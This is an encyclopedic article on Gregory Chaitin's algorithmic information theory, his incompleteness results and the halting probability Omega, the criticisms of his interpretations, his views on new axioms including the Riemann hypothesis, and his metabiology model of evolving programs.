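# Gregory Chaitin on algorithmic information, incompleteness and machine creativity

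## Chaitin's career and the idea of program size

Gregory Chaitin (born 1947) is an Argentine-American mathematician and computer scientist, and one of the founders of algorithmic information theory. The theory measures the information in an object, such as a string of bits, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Chaitin arrived at this measure as a teenager and then used it to study the limits of mathematical proof. His later writing applies the same ideas to evolution, creativity and, more briefly, artificial intelligence.

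### Career

Chaitin attended the Bronx High School of Science in New York and learned to program in a Columbia University scheme for gifted pupils. In the summer of 1965, after his first year at City College, he wrote a paper the size of a small book. He submitted it at eighteen, and the *Journal of the ACM* published it in two parts, in 1966 and 1969. According to Chaitin's timeline in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007), he moved to Buenos Aires in 1966, joined IBM Argentina as a programmer in 1967, and moved to IBM's Watson research laboratory near New York in 1975.

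For the next decade Chaitin did mathematics mostly as a sideline. John Cocke, who led IBM's 801 project to design a processor with few, simple, fast instructions, recruited him to work on register allocation. This means deciding which of a program's values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, called registers. Chaitin turned this into a graph-colouring problem. Each value is a point, and a line joins any two values that the program needs at the same time. The compiler tries to colour the points, using one colour per register, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In *Retrospective*, a later note on this work, Chaitin said that more than half of his career had been practical work.

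An invitation to write a monograph brought him back to theory in 1986. He later became a professor at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. According to IAS UM6P's *Prof. Gregory Chaitin*, he was in residence at the Institute for Advanced Studies of Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco from August 2023 to June 2024. There he finished *Philosophical Mathematics* (2023), a short history of the ideas that had occupied him.

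### Measuring information by program length

Chaitin traces the idea to the 1962 entrance exam for the Columbia scheme. He had to say what he would conclude if he found a pin on the Moon. He answered that somebody must have been there, since a pin is an artefact and a small program could describe it. He added in passing that a random thing is one that no program smaller than itself can describe.

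He forgot the remark until 1965, when he was reading John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern on matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. In their theory of games, the best strategy is to toss a coin, because if the theory gave a definite choice, the opponent could work it out and win. It occurred to Chaitin that physical chance was not strictly necessary, because a sequence of choices that nobody could compute from the theory would work just as well. Claude Shannon's information theory gave him the idea that a message is random when no encoding can shorten it, and Alan Turing's work gave him the most general decoder possible, a universal computer.

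The definition is short. Fix a universal computer U, a machine that can imitate any other when given suitable instructions. The program-size complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. In words, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. Many authors call it Kolmogorov complexity, and Chaitin writes it H(x). Running time and memory do not count.

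K(x) depends on the choice of U, but the dependence is limited enough for the measure to be useful across programming languages. Let C be another computer. Because U is universal, there is a fixed string π, in effect an interpreter for C's language written in U's, such that U(πp) = C(p) for every program p. Putting π in front of the shortest C-program for x gives a U-program for x, so the complexity of x on U is at most its complexity on C plus the length of π, which is the same for every x. If C is also universal, the argument works in the other direction too, and the two measures never differ by more than a constant.

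The constant hardly matters for long strings, but for a string of twenty bits it can outweigh everything else, and the measured size then reflects the language as much as the string. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, Chaitin (2002) listed the unimportance of the language among the theory's hidden assumptions and called it "debatable". A year later, in the lecture notes *From Philosophy to Program Size* (2003), he defended the measure by comparing it with computation time, which computer scientists measure more often. Changing the machine can alter computation time polynomially, which is much worse than adding a constant.

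The string 01 repeated 500,000 times is a million bits long, but a program to print it needs only a loop, which takes some fixed number of bits, and the number 500,000, which takes 19 bits in binary. Doubling the length of the string adds one bit to the program. A second string of a million bits records flips of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program for it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and an instruction to print it, so its complexity is about a million bits, plus roughly twenty more to state the string's length. Chaitin calls such a string algorithmically random.

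The "almost certainly" rests on a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − 10 bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1,

and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Nothing is special about ten. Fewer than one string in 2¹⁰⁰ has a program more than a hundred bits shorter, and a hundred bits is a trivial saving on a million. Short descriptions are scarce, and most strings have to go without. Proving that a particular long string is one of them is another matter, and in general impossible.

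Randomness in this sense is a property of the string, not of the process that produced it. A fair coin can come up heads a million times in a row, with the same probability as any other sequence of that length, but the resulting string is highly compressible. Randomness also comes in degrees. If three quarters of a long string's bits are 1s, a program about 81 percent as long as the string can produce it, so a random string must have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. In his first paper, Chaitin proved the stronger result that all blocks of a given size occur about equally often in random strings. The converse is false, since even a string with no apparent pattern may be compressible. The digits of π look patternless, yet a short program generates them all. Shannon's theory deals with the average compression of messages from a source, whereas K(x) applies to a single string.

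### Comprehension as compression

Chaitin used program size to describe scientific theories as well as to define randomness. *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (Chaitin, 1974) represents a scientist's observations as a string of bits and a theory as a program that calculates the string. The best theory is the shortest such program. A program as long as the observations is useless, because every string has one that simply lists the data. A scientist with a real theory can send a colleague a shorter message by sending the theory instead of the data, but if the observations are random, there is no shorter message to send.

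Chaitin later summarized this idea as "comprehension is compression" in *The Limits of Reason*, a 2006 article for *Scientific American*. By then he had found an earlier version of it in sections V and VI of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), which ask what separates a lawful world from a lawless one. However points are scattered on a sheet of paper, some equation will pass through them, so the existence of a rule does not prove that a world is lawful. Leibniz answered that when a rule is extremely complex, what conforms to it passes for irregular, and that God chose the world simplest in its hypotheses and richest in its phenomena. Chaitin's criterion replaces Leibniz's equation with a program and measures its complexity by its size in bits.

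Leibniz anticipated part of the theory but did not influence its founders. Chaitin acknowledged that none of them knew the passage and that he came to it late, through the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who had drawn attention to it in 1932. Chaitin called the line of descent from Leibniz a "rational reconstruction", a phrase he took from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Leibniz required an explanation to be simpler than what it explains, but he had no unit of complexity and no fixed language in which to write the laws, and both are needed to prove theorems about how simple an explanation is.

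One can object that a short program need not help anyone understand anything. It may take longer to run than the universe will last, or it may be unreadable. The shortest programs are especially likely to be unreadable, because Chaitin showed that a program of minimal length is itself incompressible. If a much shorter program could generate it, that shorter program, plus a fixed routine to run the result, would produce the same output in fewer bits. The perfect theory of some data would thus be a string with no pattern to help a reader understand it.

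Chaitin defended leaving running time out of the definition of complexity. He thought that including it would wreck an elegant theory. He also distinguished the information in a theory from the effort of deducing its consequences, and held that the information matters more for understanding. Simple laws of physics do not guarantee quick predictions, and much of the world's apparent complexity may come from the length of the deductions that lead from the laws to everyday experience. Still, the computation can take impractically long, and Chaitin had described an extreme case in 1974. A message of about n bits can determine every string of complexity less than n, but the time the recipient needs to work them out grows faster than any computable function of n. The alternative is to send the strings themselves, some of which are unmanageably long.

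The reply deals less well with opacity. The negative half of the slogan, that a theory as long as its data explains nothing, is hard to dispute. The positive half, that a shorter theory always means better understanding, holds only if "understanding" refers to the theory's economy and not to what a person can do with it. Chaitin came close to conceding this when he wrote that the emphasis on simplicity perhaps "says more about us than it says about the universe".

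### Who came first, and what each wanted

Three people independently developed the idea of program-size complexity in the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff issued his first proposals in 1960 and a full account in 1964. He was an American researcher in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a friend of the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the most eminent mathematicians in the Soviet Union, published in 1965. Chaitin's first paper followed in 1966.

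Chaitin has acknowledged that Solomonoff was the first to publish the idea of program size. In his 1974 paper he had already credited Solomonoff with the universal machine that makes the choice of language matter very little. These concessions are somewhat more credible because they go against his own interest. However, the author's note to his 2006 *Scientific American* article listed him as co-founder of the field with Kolmogorov and left Solomonoff out.

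Solomonoff wanted to predict future observations from past ones, and he offered no definition of randomness. Kolmogorov and Chaitin both wanted one. Chaitin asked whether a given string has structure, and by his own account he was the only one of the three who suspected that the answer had something to do with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of the kind mathematicians use can settle every question of arithmetic.

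Chaitin also took his own route to the idea. His 1966 paper began with Turing machines, the idealized computers that Turing had described thirty years earlier, and measured a program by the number of internal states the machine needed. In *Portrait of the Artist as a Young Complexity Hacker*, an introduction to the paper, Simon DeDeo observes that this would have looked like an unpromising start in 1965, when real computers and practical languages such as LISP had made Turing's model seem irrelevant. By counting states, Chaitin could not show that a small amount of structure in a string lowers its complexity. He solved this problem by counting the bits of a binary program instead, which brought him to essentially Kolmogorov's definition.

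### Solomonoff's predictions and AIXI

Solomonoff's method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction, keeps every program that fits the data and gives each one a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. The weight is the probability of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. If a program of 50 bits and a program of 60 bits both reproduce the observations so far, the shorter one carries 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer. To predict the next bit after a string x, let M(x) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then

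M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

When the next bit arrives, the method drops the programs that predicted it wrongly and repeats the calculation. This is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, that gives more complicated explanations less weight but does not discard them.

The original version had a flaw. Suppose that a program of L bits prints x and ignores anything that follows it. Adding k junk bits to the end gives 2ᵏ further programs for x, each with weight 2 to the minus (L + k), and together they weigh as much as the original. This happens for every k, so the total is infinite. The cure is to admit only self-delimiting programs, which mark their own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. One crude way to do this is to write every bit twice and finish with an unequal pair: 101 becomes 11 00 11 01. The machine stops reading at the unequal pair,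 padded copies no longer count as programs, and the weights of all the programs that halt add up to less than 1. (Their sum is Omega, the halting probability.)

Chaitin introduced self-delimiting programs in 1974 for a different reason. He wanted to be able to join a program for x to a program for y and get a program for both, adding only a constant number of bits, and that fails if the machine cannot detect where the first program ends. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin had the same idea at about the same time. In 2007 Chaitin, himself a party to the priority dispute, was still arguing that Levin's version lacked a vital part, the right definition of the complexity of one object given another. By 2023 he credited both himself and Levin. The change also let him prove that K(x) equals −log₂ P(x) to within a constant, where P(x) is the combined weight of all programs that print exactly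 x. The shortest program for x therefore accounts for at least a fixed fraction of the total, however many longer ones there are.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will ever produce the required output. Chaitin told his students in 2003 that algorithmic information theory has no practical applications. Minsky disagreed. Chaitin has recalled that when they shared a panel in New York late in Minsky's life, Minsky called the use of these ideas for prediction the decisive step since Gödel and urged people to look for workable approximations.

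The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from prediction to action in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI treats the environment as an unknown program. It considers every program that would have returned the observations and rewards received so far in response to the actions taken, and weights each by 2 to the minus its length. It then picks the first action of the plan with the highest weighted average of total future reward, and repeats the calculation after the next observation. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is uncomputable. The weighting of programs comes from Solomonoff, the planning for reward from decision theory and Hutter, and the use of self-delimiting programs from Chaitin and Levin. AIXI does not use Chaitin's definition of randomness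 or his incompleteness results to choose actions.

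## The incompleteness theorem and the halting probability Omega

Chaitin's best-known results apply program size to mathematical proof. They concern formal axiomatic theories. Such a theory is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check, so a machine can also list its theorems. Early in the twentieth century David Hilbert hoped that one such theory would settle every question in mathematics. Gödel showed in 1931 that none can. He constructed a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "This statement is unprovable". A theory that proves only true statements cannot prove this statement, so it is true.

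Turing reached incompleteness by another route in 1936. He proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A theory that could answer every such question would provide an algorithm for the problem, because one could list its theorems until the answer appeared.

### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin had his own proof of incompleteness by 1970 and gave it in full in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974). Most long strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. He asked whether a theory can prove this about a particular string.

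Take a theory T that proves only true statements, and a program that lists its theorems. Choose a number N and write a program P that does the following:

1. List the theorems of T one at a time.
2. Stop at the first theorem of the form "K(s) > N", where s is a particular string.
3. Print s and halt.

P contains the program that lists the theorems, some fixed instructions and the number N. Suppose N is 20,000 and everything else in P takes 10,000 bits. In binary, 20,000 has 15 digits, and doubling each digit and adding an end marker brings that to 32 bits, so P is 10,032 bits long. If P ever found its theorem, it would print a string that, according to the theorem, no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the search never ends and T has no theorem of this form. Yet all but finitely many strings have a complexity above 20,000, because there are only finitely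 many programs of 20,000 bits or fewer.

The same argument works for every N that exceeds the length of P. In the 1974 version, P computes its own length and uses that as the threshold instead of containing N. A theory with n bits of axioms therefore cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than n + c, where c depends on the programming language but not on the theory.

The argument adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell published and attributed to a man named Berry. The phrase "the smallest whole number that no phrase as short as this one can define" contradicts itself, because it defines that number. Chaitin replaced the vague "define" with the exact "prove in T", which turned the paradox into a limit on T. His proof needs less self-reference than Gödel's. Gödel had to construct a statement that refers to itself, whereas P only has to use its own length, which takes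 few digits to write.

### Elegant programs

Chaitin also stated the theorem in terms of programs. He calls a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output. Every output that a program can produce has at least one elegant program, but a theory that proves only truths can prove only finitely many programs elegant. To see why, let P be a program that lists the theory's theorems until it finds one stating that some program Q, longer than P, is elegant. P then runs Q and returns Q's output. But P is shorter than Q, so Q is not elegant and the theory has proved something false. A theory that proves only truths therefore cannot prove any program longer than P elegant, and only finitely many programs are no longer than P.

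Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem follows. With such an algorithm, one could discard every program that never stops, run the others and keep the shortest for each output. The resulting endless list of elegant programs would count as a theory that proves infinitely many programs elegant, which is impossible.

In December 1996, Chaitin's *Elegant Lisp Programs* presented a version of P that ran on a computer. He wrote it in his own dialect of Lisp, a language whose programs are nested lists. Because the listing of theorems never finishes, he added a function that runs an expression for a limited time and returns the theorems that have appeared so far. The code he wrapped around the theory was 410 characters long. A theory that takes N characters of this Lisp therefore cannot prove an expression elegant if the expression is longer than N + 410 characters. Chaitin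 said that the idea was simple but took a quarter of a century to program.

Robert J. Marks objected to Chaitin in Mind Matters' *Why the Unknowable Number Exists But Is Uncomputable* (2021) that this makes elegance uncomputable but not unknowable. Chaitin replied that there is no program to calculate elegance and no way to prove it. His claim about proof needs a qualification, because although each theory has a limit, a theory with further axioms may prove more programs elegant.

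### The halting probability

Facts about elegant programs overlap heavily, and a single axiom can settle many of them. One such axiom correctly states that exactly h programs of up to N bits halt. Someone who runs all these programs in parallel until h of them have halted knows that the rest never will, and can then compare the outputs to identify the elegant programs. The number h takes only about N bits to write down, but it is enough to determine which of exponentially many programs halt.

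Chaitin wanted mathematical facts with no such redundancy. He found them in the digits of the halting probability Omega:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all self-delimiting programs p that halt.

Ω is the probability that a universal computer will halt if a coin flip supplies each bit of its program. Every universal computer has its own Ω.

A toy machine with four programs shows how the sum works. The machine is not universal, and it is already known which of its programs halt.

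| Program | Probability | Halts? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | yes |
| 10 | 1/4 | no |
| 110 | 1/8 | yes |
| 111 | 1/8 | no |

The four programs are self-delimiting, and the machine's halting probability is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, or 0.101 in binary.

Suppose you know only the first two bits, 0.10, and want to know which programs of up to two bits halt. You can run all four programs, adding the probability of each one when it halts, until the total reaches 0.10, or one half. This happens once program 0 has halted. If program 10 halted later, it would add a quarter and bring the total to at least 0.11. That would contradict the bits you were given, so program 10 never halts.

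The same method works for a universal computer. Given the first N bits of Ω, one runs all programs until the total reaches the number those bits represent. If another program of up to N bits halted after that, it would add at least 2^(−N) and push the total above Ω. Every program of up to N bits that has not yet halted will therefore run for ever.

These bits would be very useful if anyone had them. Chaitin (2002), in *Meta-Mathematics and the Foundations of Mathematics*, gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers. One can write a program that searches for a counterexample and halts only if it finds one. If that program has N bits, the first N bits of Ω determine whether the hypothesis is true. The calculation would be finite, but its running time grows much faster than exponentially with N.

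In *Meta Math!* (2005), Chaitin describes approximating Ω from below by running every program of up to N bits for N seconds and adding the probabilities of those that have halted. As N increases, the total rises towards Ω. But nobody can tell how close it is, because a short program that has run for a billion years may still halt and add a large amount.

### Why a theory can fix only finitely many bits

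The first N bits of Ω can be compressed by at most a constant number of bits. Given those bits, a program can find every halting program of up to N bits, collect their outputs and print a string that is not among them, which therefore has complexity greater than N. The instructions for doing this have a fixed length, so any program that produces the first N bits of Ω must have at least N − c bits, for some constant c. This incompressibility also implies that all blocks of digits of a given length occur equally often in Ω in the long run, in any base. When Chaitin wrote *Meta Math!*, nobody knew how to prove this for π.

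A counting argument proves the limit on theories. Suppose a theory of t bits proves the values of k bits of Ω, scattered among the first n. A program could run the theory to get those k bits and carry the other n − k bits as raw data. This program would produce the first n bits of Ω and be about t + (n − k) bits long, plus a constant. But no program for the first n bits can be shorter than n − c bits, where c is a constant, so k cannot exceed t by more than a constant. Chaitin designed a universal computer in 1998 for which he calculated this last constant to be 15,328. The argument again requires that the theory prove only truths.

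It is still possible to compute a few bits of Ω. In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu computed the first 64 bits for one machine, chosen because its short programs were simple enough to analyse. They ran these programs and proved that those which had not stopped never would. No algorithm can do this for all programs, but people can do it case by case for short ones. They also had to deal with programs longer than 64 bits, because their contributions to Ω could carry into the first 64 bits. Chaitin's theorem allows such results because its limit on the number of bits a theory can determine includes a constant. For his own machine, the constant is large enough that even a very small theory could determine thousands of bits without exceeding the limit.

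### Omega in whole-number equations

Chaitin translated Ω into Diophantine equations, for which one seeks whole-number solutions, to show that uncomputable real numbers matter to ordinary mathematics. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, had shown how to turn any program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. In a later version, which allows unknowns as exponents, the equation has exactly one solution if the program halts and none if it does not.

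For each n and k, Chaitin took a program that calculates the kth approximation to Ω, then halts if its nth bit is 1 and loops for ever if it is 0. As k increases, the nth bit of the approximation eventually settles at its true value, so the program halts for all sufficiently large k if that value is 1 and for only finitely many k if it is 0. With k as one more unknown, the equation for a given n has infinitely many solutions if the nth bit of Ω is 1 and finitely many if it is 0.

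Chaitin mentioned an equation with similar behaviour in 1974, without a proof. In 1987 he wrote out such an equation in full. It has about 17,000 variables and fills some 200 pages.

Toby Ord and Tien D. Kieu found another encoding in 2003, in which the number of solutions is always finite, and is odd if the nth bit of Ω is 1 and even if it is 0. Their equation has one solution for each positive whole number below 2ⁿΩ. If Ω began 0.1011 in binary, for example, 2³Ω would lie between 5 and 6. The equation for n = 3 would then have five solutions, and because five is odd, the third bit would be 1.

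### The dispute over what the theorems mean

In 2002 Chaitin wrote that each bit of Ω is a fact "true for no reason, it's true by accident". In his 2023 book he added that the bits violate Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything true is true for a reason. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen had already called the "no reason" claim false in *Exploring Randomness and The Unknowable*, his 2001 review of two of Chaitin's books for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He argued that each bit has a reason for being 0 or 1, namely whether certain machines halt.

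Raatikainen uses "reason" to mean whatever makes a statement true, while Chaitin uses it to mean a proof. In *Meta Math!*, Chaitin adds that the proof must start from principles simpler than the fact itself. He also warns there that mathematics is not arbitrary (2 + 2 never equals 5) and says that "irreducible" is a better word for Ω than "random". With these qualifications, the theorem supports Chaitin, but only for large collections of bits. It does not show that each bit is true for no reason, because a single bit carries too little information to exceed what a theory contains. Calude, Dinneen and Shu proved the values of 64 bits.

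The other disputed claim is that a theory's information content limits what it can prove. Chaitin wrote in 1974 that if a set of theorems contains t bits of information, it cannot be derived from axioms with fewer than t bits. This is true almost by definition if the set is everything that the theory proves. But he later made the same claim about individual theorems, and it is false for those. For example, from the short axiom that every number x is less than x + 1, one can derive the same statement about a particular random number a million digits long, which is far more complex than the axiom.

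Raatikainen used the same axiom to show that a theory's complexity does not measure its strength. A theory whose axioms are an enormous list of separate facts of the form n < n + 1 can be extremely complex, yet it proves less than the single general axiom. The axioms of set theory, by contrast, are compact and suffice for all known mathematics. Two theories can also differ greatly in strength and still have the same limit on proofs of complexity. So although this limit rises with the length of the axioms, it does not show how much a theory can prove within it.

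Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, had also argued that the limit depends on how one codes programs. He showed that, for any given theory, one can choose a programming language that gives the shortest code to the program that lists the theory's theorems, and the next 10^(10^10) codes to programs that the theory can prove to halt. In this language the theory has the least possible complexity, yet it can determine a vast number of digits of Ω, which in decimal notation are a 4 followed by a very long run of 9s.

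This shows that the bound is not an absolute measure of a theory's power. It does not refute Chaitin's theorem, because the constant also depends on the language, and in this language it is enormous. Michiel van Lambalgen had raised similar objections in 1989, and Torkel Franzén raised them again in his 2005 guide to the use and abuse of Gödel's theorem.

Calude and Helmut Jürgensen defended Chaitin's principle in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005) by changing the measure to a statement's program-size complexity minus its length. A statement about a random million-digit number is complex mainly because it is long, so it does not rank as highly complex on this measure. They proved that, for any sound theory strong enough for arithmetic, the new measure has a fixed bound that no theorem exceeds, and that this holds however statements are coded as numbers. This rescues a version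 of the principle, but complexity still cannot be the only source of incompleteness, because another theorem of Gödel's shows that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove the quite short statement that it is consistent.

Raatikainen also disputed Chaitin's claim to have "the strongest possible version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem". The halting problem and Ω are equally hard. An oracle for the halting problem, an imagined device that answers every halting question correctly, would be enough to compute Ω. Adding to ordinary arithmetic every true statement that some program never halts would also settle all of Ω's bits. Yet even this enlarged theory, which no program can list, does not prove a fairly natural statement about finite sets that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published in 1977. In this sense their statement is harder to prove than any bit of Ω. Raatikainen is right on this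 point. Ω is distinctive because it packs the answers to the halting problem so tightly.

### *Meta Math!* and its reception

*Meta Math!* presents these results to general readers as a history of ideas from Leibniz to Ω. It includes two chapters of arguments against the existence of real numbers and a final chapter on creativity. Chaitin credits the French mathematician Émile Borel with the idea behind his incompleteness proofs, although he admits that he could not find the passage again and may have dreamed it. In 1927 Borel also imagined an ancestor of Ω, a real number whose successive digits answer every yes-or-no question that one can ask in French.

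In *Book Review* (2008), Elwes made fun of the book's "punchy prose style", with its bold type and exclamation marks. He also could not see what Chaitin meant by being against real numbers, when so much of the book relies on them. He found Ω unsatisfying, but less so once Chaitin had translated it into Diophantine equations.

Chaitin's earlier popular books had divided reviewers more sharply. Raatikainen complained that they recycled the same lectures and gave a distorted history of the field. Calude, in *The Unknowable in Math Rev & Zbl Math*, praised *The Unknowable* (1999) as clear, understandable and hands-on. Calude was not a neutral reviewer, since Chaitin later finished *Meta Math!* at Calude's research centre in Auckland.

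## Creativity as new axioms and as evolving software

Chaitin takes Gödel's incompleteness theorem as good news for mathematics, though many people take it as bad news. He argues that because no single theory can settle every question, mathematics offers unlimited scope for imagination. In an essay for the journal *Inference*, he credited the logician Emil Post with the same reading and called incompleteness the first step towards a mathematical theory of creativity.

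### Axioms accepted for their consequences

Mathematicians who want to prove more than their axioms allow have to add new ones. Traditionally an axiom had to be simple and self-evident. Chaitin thinks such axioms cannot be enough, because they contain little information, which limits how many bits of Ω they can determine. In *The Halting Probability Omega* he therefore proposed adding complicated axioms and justifying them by their usefulness, as physicists justify laws. He calls this view quasi-empirical, a term he took from Lakatos, though he admitted that Lakatos might not have approved of his use of it.

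Chaitin found support in two essays by Gödel. In the first, published in 1944, Gödel discussed Russell's comparison of axioms to laws of nature. Physicists accept a law because their observations follow from it, and mathematicians could likewise accept an axiom because elementary facts, such as those of arithmetic, follow from it. Gödel added that some old problems might have remained unsolved because nobody had found the necessary axioms.

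In the second essay, from 1947, Gödel proposed that an axiom gains support if it gives short proofs of results that mathematicians can also prove without it, but only with more difficulty. His example was the axioms for the real numbers. Number theorists use real numbers to prove theorems about whole numbers, and can often confirm these theorems later by elementary methods. Gödel thought that an axiom with enough such consequences would deserve acceptance in the same sense as a well-established physical theory, even if it was not self-evident.

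Chaitin's example of an axiom accepted in this way is projective determinacy, which concerns infinite games. Two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and a rule determines the winner from the sequence they produce. The axiom states that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever a formula about whole numbers and real numbers can express the rule. The axiom is far from obvious, but it settles many questions about sets of real numbers that the standard axioms leave open.

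Chaitin wrote in 2023 that set theorists had decided to add this axiom. That is too strong, because although many of them accept it, it is not one of the standard axioms. Another reason they have to believe it is that it follows from axioms about very large infinite sets that many find plausible in their own right.

### The Riemann hypothesis and P ≠ NP

Four books on the Riemann hypothesis published in May 2003 prompted Chaitin to discuss, in *Thoughts on the Riemann Hypothesis*, whether mathematicians should adopt it as an axiom. The hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. If true, it limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a standard estimate. He called it one of "the two best candidates" for useful new axioms. The other was P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He thought both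 had persuasive evidence and important consequences. Most mathematicians replied that they simply had to work harder on the proofs, but Chaitin raised the possibility that there is no proof.

Nobody could prove that the Riemann hypothesis needs to be added as an axiom without also proving the hypothesis itself. If it were false, the zeta function would have a zero in the wrong place, and a calculation could confirm this. So if the existing axioms cannot settle the hypothesis, there is no such zero and the hypothesis is true. Chaitin concluded that the need for the new axiom "must remain a matter of faith". He had already written in *The Berry Paradox* (1994) that he suspected classical open questions of this kind were often independent of the usual axioms, but that this could not be proved.

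On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. As Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. P ≠ NP was still open in early December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026).

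By Chaitin's own standard, the Riemann hypothesis is therefore no longer a candidate for a new axiom. He wrote in 2003 that new axioms can never be proved, because "if they can, they're theorems, not axioms".

Chaitin gave too much weight to the lack of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had proved that the bits of Ω are irreducible, but he had no such result for the hypothesis, only the fact that mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859. That failure was equally compatible with a very long proof. Irreducibility, in his sense, depends on how much information the axioms contain, not on how long the deduction from them is. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reported that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. But the proof starts from Lean's general axioms, none of which is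 about prime numbers. For the same reason, the lack of a proof of P ≠ NP is weak evidence that it needs to be an axiom.

Chaitin was right to trust the evidence that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Anyone who had adopted it as an axiom in 2003 would have derived nothing false from it, but it is less clear what they would have gained. When asked about this at the time, Chaitin called the question beside the point. Yet number theorists were already proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", which gave them its consequences without committing them to its truth.

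Computational evidence can also mislead. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that a particular estimate of the number of primes up to x is always too high. This held for every x checked, up to very large values, but J. E. Littlewood proved that it eventually fails. Stanley Skewes later showed that it fails somewhere below 10^(10^(10^34)). Chaitin told this story himself in 2003 but did not believe that it discredited computational evidence, though he gave no reason.

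### Evolution as a random walk among programs

Chaitin also looked for creativity in biology. It had long bothered him that Darwin's theory had inspired no fundamental mathematical theory. Von Neumann had compared organisms to computers in 1948, and Chaitin credits him with recognizing that both depend on software. Chaitin therefore replaced DNA with computer programs and studied how they evolve under random mutation. He called this metabiology, set out its main theorems in *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity* (Chaitin, 2010), and presented it to general readers in *Proving Darwin* (2012). He later called that book's title an exaggeration, explaining that commercial publishers want to sell books.

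The main model has a single organism, which is a program that computes a positive integer and halts. It evolves as follows:

1. Choose a mutation at random. The mutation is itself a self-delimiting program, which takes the organism as input and produces a new program. A mutation of n bits has probability 2^(−n).
2. If the new program computes a larger integer, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays.
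3. Repeat.

Chaitin chose large integers as the goal because naming them takes endless ingenuity. A short program can print a row of nines, a slightly cleverer one can raise that number to its own power, and there is always a way to name a larger number. The Busy Beaver function, BB(N), gives the largest integer that any program of up to N bits can compute, and it grows faster than any computable function. Chaitin says that an organism that reaches BB(N) has achieved N bits of creativity.

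The model connects to incompleteness because a number as large as BB(N) is enough to compute almost N bits of Ω. An organism that keeps improving will therefore go beyond what any given theory can prove.

The model needs an oracle for the halting problem in two places, so no computer can run it. A mutation may run forever without producing a new organism, and a new organism may run forever without producing an integer. The oracle identifies both cases so that the process can discard them.

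### How fast the programs evolve

Chaitin compared three ways of choosing mutations. The slowest is exhaustive search, which starts from scratch each time. Some mutation of about N bits replaces the existing organism with a program for BB(N). The probability of choosing it is about 2^(−N), so finding it takes about 2^N attempts, and each further bit of creativity doubles the search time.

The fastest method uses organisms that contain a proposed lower bound on Ω. Such an organism lists halting programs and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches the bound. It then outputs the number of programs it needed, so a higher bound gives a larger integer. But if the bound is above Ω, the total never reaches it and the organism never halts.

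Chaitin's mutations raise the bound by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose Ω is about 0.70 and the bound starts at zero. The first mutation raises the bound to 0.5 and succeeds. The second would raise it to 0.75, which is too high, so the oracle rejects it. The third raises the bound to 0.625, and the fourth to 0.6875. Each attempt determines one more bit of Ω, so after N attempts the organism's integer is about as large as BB(N). Chaitin called this case "intelligent design", with himself as the designer, because he chose the mutations and their order.

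Random evolution can use the same mutations. The mutation that adds 2^(−k) is a short program, because its instructions are the same for every k and only the number k changes. It therefore turns up about once in every k attempts, or somewhat less often. Waiting for the first mutation, then the second, and so on up to the Nth takes roughly N² attempts in total. Mutations that turn up in the wrong order do no harm, because any mutation that produces a smaller integer is rejected.

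The table gives the number of attempts needed to reach about BB(N), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Attempts | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2^N | about 10^30 |
| Random cumulative evolution | N² | 10,000 |
| Mutations chosen by hand | N | 100 |

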